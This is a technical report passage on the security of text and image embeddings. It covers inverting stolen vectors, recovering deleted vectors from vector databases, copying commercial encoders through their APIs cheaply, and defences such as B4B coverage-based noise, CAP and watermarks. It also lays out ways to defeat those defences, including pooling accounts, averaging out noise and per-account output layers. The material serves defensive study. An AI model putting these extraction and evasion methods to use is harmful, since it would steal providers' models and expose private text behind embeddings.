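Preventing the theft of embeddings protects the text from any inversion attack the thief might have used. Morris and colleagues say that companies should guard embeddings as carefully as the text they came from, and Elaasar and Lopes add that vectors should be subject to the same retention limits as the text. Compressing vectors to save memory is no substitute for these measures. In *Ghost Vectors*, the attack kept 93% of its ROUGE-L score when each number was stored in 8 bits instead of 32.

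Deleting old vectors reduces what a thief can take only if the database erases them, and many don't. Databases often store vectors in an HNSW index, a network that links each vector to its neighbours. Removing a vector can break these links, so it is quicker to mark it as deleted and leave it out of search results. Chakraborttii and colleagues put 5,000 Wikipedia texts into the database ChromaDB, deleted 500 of them, and then recovered all 500 vectors from the files on disk. The FAISS index they tested has no delete function. Weaviate's files grew after the deletion, which suggests that its vectors were still there, although the researchers couldn't extract them.

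Vec2text recovered about a quarter of the names and nearly half of the places from the deleted vectors of 98 biographies of living people. In 1,000 invented clinical records, it recovered half of the surnames and 28% of the diagnoses, but no dates of birth. It recovered almost nothing from real intensive-care notes until the researchers retrained it on medical text. Auditing every request to the database would not detect this attack, because the attacker reads the files directly.

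The proposed remedy is to encrypt deleted vectors and destroy the key. This took 2.5 milliseconds for 500 vectors and reduced recovery to zero. The encrypted vectors stayed in the index and made searches slightly worse, with 90.4% of the correct top ten results still appearing. An ordinary database deletion isn't enough to destroy the key, because it can leave the key readable on disk.

Chakraborttii and colleagues rate destroying the encryption key far above rebuilding the index without the deleted vectors, because a thief may have copied the old files before the rebuild. But destroying the key has the same weakness if the system encrypts a vector only when deleting it, because any earlier copy, including the company's own backups, still contains the original vector.

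## Can it prevent someone from copying the embedding model?

Copying a hosted encoder through its API requires sending queries, so auditing has a better chance of preventing this than of preventing embedding inversion. But each returned embedding reveals a lot about the encoder, so an attacker needs fairly few queries, and these can be ordinary pictures and sentences like those honest customers send.

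### Why vectors give so much away

A classifier that returns one of 1,000 labels reveals at most 10 bits of information per query. A typical image encoder returns 2,048 numbers, and the attacker can train the copy to match each one.

In *On the Difficulty of Defending Self-Supervised Learning against Model Extraction*, Dziedzic, Dhawan and colleagues (2022) copied one encoder in two ways, from its vectors and from the labels of a classifier built on it. To compare the copies, they trained a simple classifier on each copy's vectors. On small photographs in ten classes, the classifier was 75.5% accurate with the copy made from vectors and 66.9% with the copy made from labels. On pictures of house numbers, which the labels didn't cover, the accuracies were 69.6% and 38.1%.

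In the paper's most successful attack on a larger encoder, the attacker sends a photograph, receives its vector, and adjusts the copy to bring its own vector for that photograph closer to the original's than to the original's vectors for other photographs. The original was trained on about 1.2 million ImageNet photographs.

| Queries used for the copy | Photographs, 10 classes | Photographs, 100 classes | Clothing |
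|---|---|---|---|
| 50,000 | 65.2% | 35.1% | 88.5% |
| 100,000 | 68.1% | 38.9% | 89.0% |
| 250,000 | 80.0% | 57.0% | 90.2% |
| The original encoder | 90.3% | 71.5% | 91.9% |

The attacker needed only about a fifth as many photographs as the original encoder was trained on to make a copy that was nearly as good on easy tasks and clearly worse on hard ones. A smaller encoder was copied almost perfectly (76.9% against 79.0%) with only 9,000 queries, although the attacker in that test had photographs from the same collection as the encoder's training data.

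### Copying encoders that companies sell

Tamber, Xian and Lin (2024), in *Can't Hide Behind the API*, copied two commercial text encoders, OpenAI's text-embedding-3-large and Cohere's embed-english-v3.0. They collected vectors for about 8.7 million web passages and search queries from MS MARCO, then trained BERT, an older free language model, to return the same vectors. The training minimised

loss = −(1/n) Σ tᵢ · sᵢ / (‖tᵢ‖ ‖sᵢ‖)

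where tᵢ is the original's vector for a text and sᵢ is the copy's. This is the average cosine similarity with a minus sign, so it reaches its lowest value, −1, when every pair of vectors points in the same direction.

The vectors cost about $88 from OpenAI and $68 from Cohere. With the rent of a graphics card, each copy cost less than $300. The scores below are NDCG@10, here out of 100, for the larger of two versions of BERT:

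| Encoder | Searches of MS MARCO passages | Searches of other collections |
|---|---|---|
| Cohere, original | 71.1 | 52.8 |
| Cohere, copy | 71.8 | 47.1 |
| OpenAI, original | 71.7 | 52.5 |
| OpenAI, copy | 68.8 | 46.7 |

The copies did well on the kind of text they had trained on and lost about a tenth of the score on other text. Far fewer queries still produced a usable copy. A customer with a modest archive sends 100,000 texts in an afternoon. With that many pairs, which cost roughly a dollar, a smaller copy of Cohere's encoder scored 67.5 on MS MARCO and one of OpenAI's scored 59.4.

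*Embedding Inference Attack* notes that this experiment assumes unrestricted access to the API. This is fair, but Tamber and colleagues used the live services, which did not prevent the copying.

Cohere's encoder was the easier one to copy, probably because it also started from BERT. Tamber and colleagues guessed that it started from BERT by looking at the company's public tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens. They advise providers to keep such details private and to start from a model that outsiders can't identify. Cohere also gives away its vectors for MS MARCO, so an attacker can train on those without querying the encoder.

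### Why the usual audits suit encoders badly

Dziedzic and colleagues reviewed existing defences and found that most rely on something an encoder lacks. Auditing requires a baseline of normal traffic, but a general-purpose encoder accepts almost any input, and PRADA in particular misses attackers who send natural images. Calibrated proof of work uses class probabilities to set the difficulty of its puzzles, and an encoder doesn't return class probabilities.

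A search for near-duplicates would catch attackers who send two altered versions of each image, as some copying methods require. But the direct method above sends only one version and works at least as well in most tests. The researchers also tried adding random noise to everybody's vectors, which lowered the copy's accuracy by up to 10% and honest customers' accuracy by 1% to 2%.

### B4B and the space an account has covered

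In *Bucks for Buckets (B4B)*, Dubiński, Pawlak and colleagues (2023) designed an audit specifically for encoders that doesn't need a sample of normal traffic. It relies on the idea that a customer with one task, such as sorting photographs of clothes, receives vectors from a small region of the embedding space, while someone copying the whole encoder needs vectors from all of it.

To measure this, B4B divides the space into 4,096 buckets using locality-sensitive hashing, which tends to put similar vectors in the same bucket. This is usually done by drawing random directions and recording whether a vector's dot product with each one is positive or negative. Twelve directions give 2¹² = 4,096 combinations of signs.

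Two directions are enough to show how it works on the three invented embeddings from the start of this report:

| Text | Result for (1, −1, 0) | Result for (−1, 0, 2) | Bucket |
|---|---|---|---|
| The invoice is overdue | 0.8 | −0.5 | + − |
| Payment has not arrived | 0.6 | −0.6 | + − |
| The cat is asleep | −0.8 | 0.5 | − + |

An account that sends the first two texts fills one of the four buckets, so its coverage is 25%. Sending the third text fills a second bucket and raises the account's coverage to 50%.

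B4B then adds random noise to each vector it returns. The standard deviation of the noise depends on the account's coverage c:

σ = λ × (e^(ln(α/λ) × c/β) − 1)

The provider chooses β, the coverage it considers too high, and α, the noise it wants at that point. The small constant λ keeps the noise close to zero until then. Dubiński and colleagues used β = 0.8, α = 1 and λ = 0.000001, which gives these values:

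| Buckets filled | Noise (σ) |
|---|---|
| 30% | 0.0002 |
| 50% | 0.006 |
| 70% | 0.18 |
| 80% | 1 |

At these settings, the noise grows by a factor of about 5.6 for every ten percentage points of added coverage. Classifiers trained on the vectors did no better than guessing once σ reached roughly 0.5. In the researchers' measurements, 50,000 images from an ordinary classification task filled less than 30% of the buckets, while about 100,000 varied ImageNet photographs filled 80%.

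An attacker could try to keep each account's coverage low by opening several accounts and pooling the vectors. To hinder this, B4B applies a different secret transformation to each account's vectors. It might shuffle the order of the numbers, insert constants among them, or apply an affine transformation, which multiplies the vector by a matrix and adds a fixed vector. Two accounts that send the same photograph then get different vectors, and the attacker has to learn how to convert one account's format into the other's before combining the results.

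### What B4B achieved in tests

The tests used two image encoders. These results are for the first and show accuracy in sorting small photographs into ten classes. An attacker's accuracy is that of a classifier built on the stolen copy.

| Who sends the queries | Queries | Without B4B | With B4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest customer | The task's own images | 90.4% | 90.2% |
| Attacker, ImageNet photographs | 50,000 | 65.2% | 35.7% |
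| Attacker, ImageNet photographs | 100,000 | 68.1% | 12.0% |
| Attacker, photographs from the web | 100,000 | 64.9% | 41.0% |
| Attacker with two accounts | 50,000 each | – | 39.6% |
| Attacker with six accounts | About 16,700 each | – | 26.6% |

Accuracy for honest customers fell by less than one percentage point on every task. This is better than adding the same noise for everyone, which in the researchers' comparison either harmed honest customers as well as attackers or failed to protect the model.

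The 12.0% figure overstates the defence's strength. An attacker who had sent 100,000 photographs could discard the second, noisier half of the answers and train on the first half, which gives 35.7% accuracy. An attacker who knew about the defence would watch for when more queries stopped helping. Querying with web photographs from a collection called LAION gave even higher accuracy. On the easy clothing task, even the copy made from 100,000 ImageNet queries remained 69.6% accurate. So B4B is useful, roughly halving the copy's accuracy on the ten-class task, but the attacker still gets a partly accurate copy.

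### Customers who need the whole space

All the honest customers in these tests had narrow tasks. A library making 100,000 varied photographs searchable would fill about as many buckets as the attacker did, so B4B would treat it the same way. The library would get clean vectors for the first pictures it uploaded, but nearly random ones by the end. If the provider never reset the count, the library's later searches would be noisy too.

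Embeddings can go from good to useless quite suddenly as noise increases. When Morris and colleagues added noise to text vectors of length 1, search hardly suffered at σ = 0.01 but collapsed at 0.1. On the curve above, an account passes 0.01 when it has filled 53% of the buckets and 0.1 at 67%. A provider of text embeddings would have to choose its own settings, but any steep curve will give some customers embeddings too noisy to use.

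Dubiński and colleagues set the limit at 80% partly to leave room for more complex tasks, and they warn that a 50% limit might harm some of them. They also acknowledge that tuning is hard to automate. Unlike B4B, *Caliber* (2026), which deals with APIs that return confidence scores, assumes that providers can't reliably distinguish extraction from legitimate heavy use because the volumes and distributions overlap. That seems closer to the truth for encoders, whose largest customers are often building search indexes.

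A provider can reduce the problem by changing the penalty. Dubiński and colleagues suggest charging users more as coverage grows, or requiring them to perform computation, wait or reserve disk space. A library could then pay more and still get correct vectors, but so could a well-funded attacker.

The secret transformations can also disrupt search. Dubiński and colleagues tested them by training classifiers, which can adapt to a stretched or shifted space. A search engine compares vectors directly, and a general affine transformation can change which documents are nearest. Shuffling and secret rotations avoid this problem, but even then, a company with two accounts could no longer search one account's documents with the other's queries.

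### Attackers who want only part of the encoder

B4B offers almost no protection against an attacker who only needs the copy to work on a narrow range of images. Dziedzic and colleagues also copied their ImageNet encoder using 50,000 images from the ten-class collection alone and a simpler training method that only compares matching vectors. This copy was 75.7% accurate on that collection, better than the 68.1% for a copy made with 100,000 ImageNet photographs, but only 27.3% accurate on a different collection of photographs.

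By Dubiński and colleagues' measurements, those 50,000 images would fill less than 30% of the buckets, so the noise would stay below 0.0002 and barely affect the attack.

An attacker who copies the encoder for only one kind of text gets a small part of its value, and a provider worried about competitors may accept that. A law firm whose vectors were stolen has more reason to worry, because the attacker only needs a copy that works on legal documents to invert them.

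### Attackers with many accounts, and attackers who remove the noise

In the tests with several accounts, the attacker sent the same 10,000 photographs from each account and used the paired answers to learn the conversion. Using more accounts made the copy worse, and Dubiński and colleagues report that with ten accounts there was no usable data left.

That last result follows from the attacker's budget of 100,000 queries, all of which went on the shared photographs when there were ten accounts. *What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?* (2026) argues that a defence is meaningful only against a stated attacker with set numbers of queries and distinct inputs. The B4B result is an example. With 20,000 queries per account, half would still be useful, and the attacker could add accounts indefinitely. At the prices Tamber and colleagues paid, doubling the number of queries would cost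 less than another $100.

The attacker may not need 10,000 shared photographs either. For vectors of 2,048 numbers, 2,049 sufficiently different pairs determine an affine conversion exactly if there is no noise. Noise would raise the number of pairs needed. Dubiński and colleagues found that one of their transformations, which turns each vector into a string of ones and zeros, was much harder to reverse, but it also reduced accuracy more for honest customers (88.8% instead of 90.4%).

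An attacker might avoid the conversion altogether by giving one copy a separate final layer for each account and training them all together. Tamber and colleagues' copies already end in a linear layer that stretches BERT's vectors to the length of the original's, and the vectors from just before that layer worked about as well for search. Each account's layer would learn that account's transformation, so the accounts would not have to share any photographs. Dubiński and colleagues consider only attackers who convert between accounts, so this is a guess, but it would work most naturally against the shuffles and affine transformations that do least harm to customers.

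An attacker might also be able to remove the noise that B4B adds to its vectors. *BESA* (2025) presents an attack on encoders whose providers perturb the vectors, and tries to recover the clean vectors before training the copy. Even without special methods, an attacker could send the same photograph repeatedly and average the answers. If B4B draws fresh noise each time, averaging 100 answers cuts the noise to a tenth, and the repeats don't increase coverage because they all fall in the same bucket. A provider could return the same noisy vector for identical photographs, but the attacker could then crop each one slightly. A detector of near-duplicates might help against that.

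### Coverage in text

Dubiński and colleagues tested B4B only on images. The nearest evidence about text comes from CAP, which Kulkarni, Boenisch and Dziedzic (2026) describe in *Stealing and Defending the Ends of LLMs*. CAP applies the idea of coverage to prompt-tuned language models, perturbing their outputs according to how much of the space a user has covered. A company adapts such a model to a task by training a short series of numbers that goes in front of every prompt.

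Liu and colleagues included CAP in their comparison of detectors and reported that it reduced the accuracy of stolen copies from 86–94% to 51–53%. Legitimate users got 79–88% accuracy with CAP in place. A copy is rarely better than its original, so these users would probably have had at least 86–94% without the defence. CAP therefore seems to lower their accuracy by several points, noticeably more than B4B did on its narrow image tasks.

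Liu and colleagues also tested CAP's coverage score as a detector, without the perturbation. In a form close to the original, it flagged 21.4% of attackers and 1.9% of benign users. They then adapted it to their own traffic windows. Flagging only unusually high coverage caught 28.6% of pure attack windows, with a false alarm rate of 6.6%. Flagging unusually low coverage as well caught all of them, but raised the false alarm rate to 12.6%.

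Much of the attack traffic covered less of the space than normal traffic did, presumably because the attackers kept to one subject or one template. This is a problem for any defence that penalises wide coverage. Those attacks targeted language models, and someone copying a whole text encoder would have to cover more of the space. Still, the assumption that attackers cover more of the space than customers, which held for B4B's images, can fail for text.

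### Watermarks

A watermark can help to prove copying afterwards but doesn't prevent it. Dziedzic and colleagues trained an encoder so that its vectors revealed roughly how far an image had been rotated, which encoders normally learn to ignore. A small secret program could read the rotation from the vectors. It did no better than chance on an independently trained encoder, but significantly better on copies made with 10,000 or 50,000 queries. The method requires retraining the encoder, and it fails if the thief guesses the secret.

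For text, providers can use a backdoor watermark, which makes the encoder behave in a secret, recognisable way on certain inputs. WARDEN is an example, and *From Essence to Defense* (2025) proposes a newer watermark that adapts to the meaning of the text.

A provider can check for a watermark only if it can query the suspected copy. The check may work against a competitor who sells access to a copy, but it cannot work against an attacker who keeps the copy on a private machine to invert stolen vectors.

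### Inverting vectors with a copied encoder

An attacker who has copied the encoder can invert embeddings without querying the provider again. They can run an attack such as vec2text or ZSInvert on the copy and send it as many guesses as they like.

How much text this recovers depends on how closely the copy's vectors match the original's. Tamber and colleagues tested the match differently, by embedding searches with the copy and looking them up in an index built with the original. On the collections outside MS MARCO, the copy of Cohere's model scored 51.9, against 52.8 when the original embedded the searches too. The copy of OpenAI's model scored 47.4, against 52.5. The copies' vectors are close enough to the originals' to find the right documents.

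Exact recovery needs a much closer match between the copy and the original model. In the Nabo Gass example, a guess with the wrong date of birth already had a similarity of 0.99. If the copy's errors are larger than the remaining difference, the attacker can't tell one date from another, but may still learn the subject and many of the words. Huang and colleagues' imitation encoder, trained on 8,000 leaked pairs, recovered little text. Tamber and colleagues trained their copies on about a thousand times as many pairs, which ought to work better, but they didn't try inversion.

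An attacker can also train both the copy and the inverter on the same vectors from the real encoder. Elaasar and Lopes trained the vec2text inverter on MS MARCO, the collection that Tamber and colleagues used for copying. The attacker could then use the copy only to embed the inverter's guesses, so the provider would receive none of the follow-up queries that stateful detection is meant to catch.

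B4B's secret transformations might do more to protect the law firm's vectors than to prevent copying. A model copied through the attacker's account would produce vectors in a different format from the firm's. To convert between the two formats, the attacker would need some of the firm's texts paired with their vectors. ALGEN's results suggest that about a thousand pairs are enough for a rough conversion.

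Once the attacker has a good copy of the model, banning the account comes too late. The provider can release a new encoder with a different embedding space, but the copy will still work on any stolen vectors that the old encoder produced.
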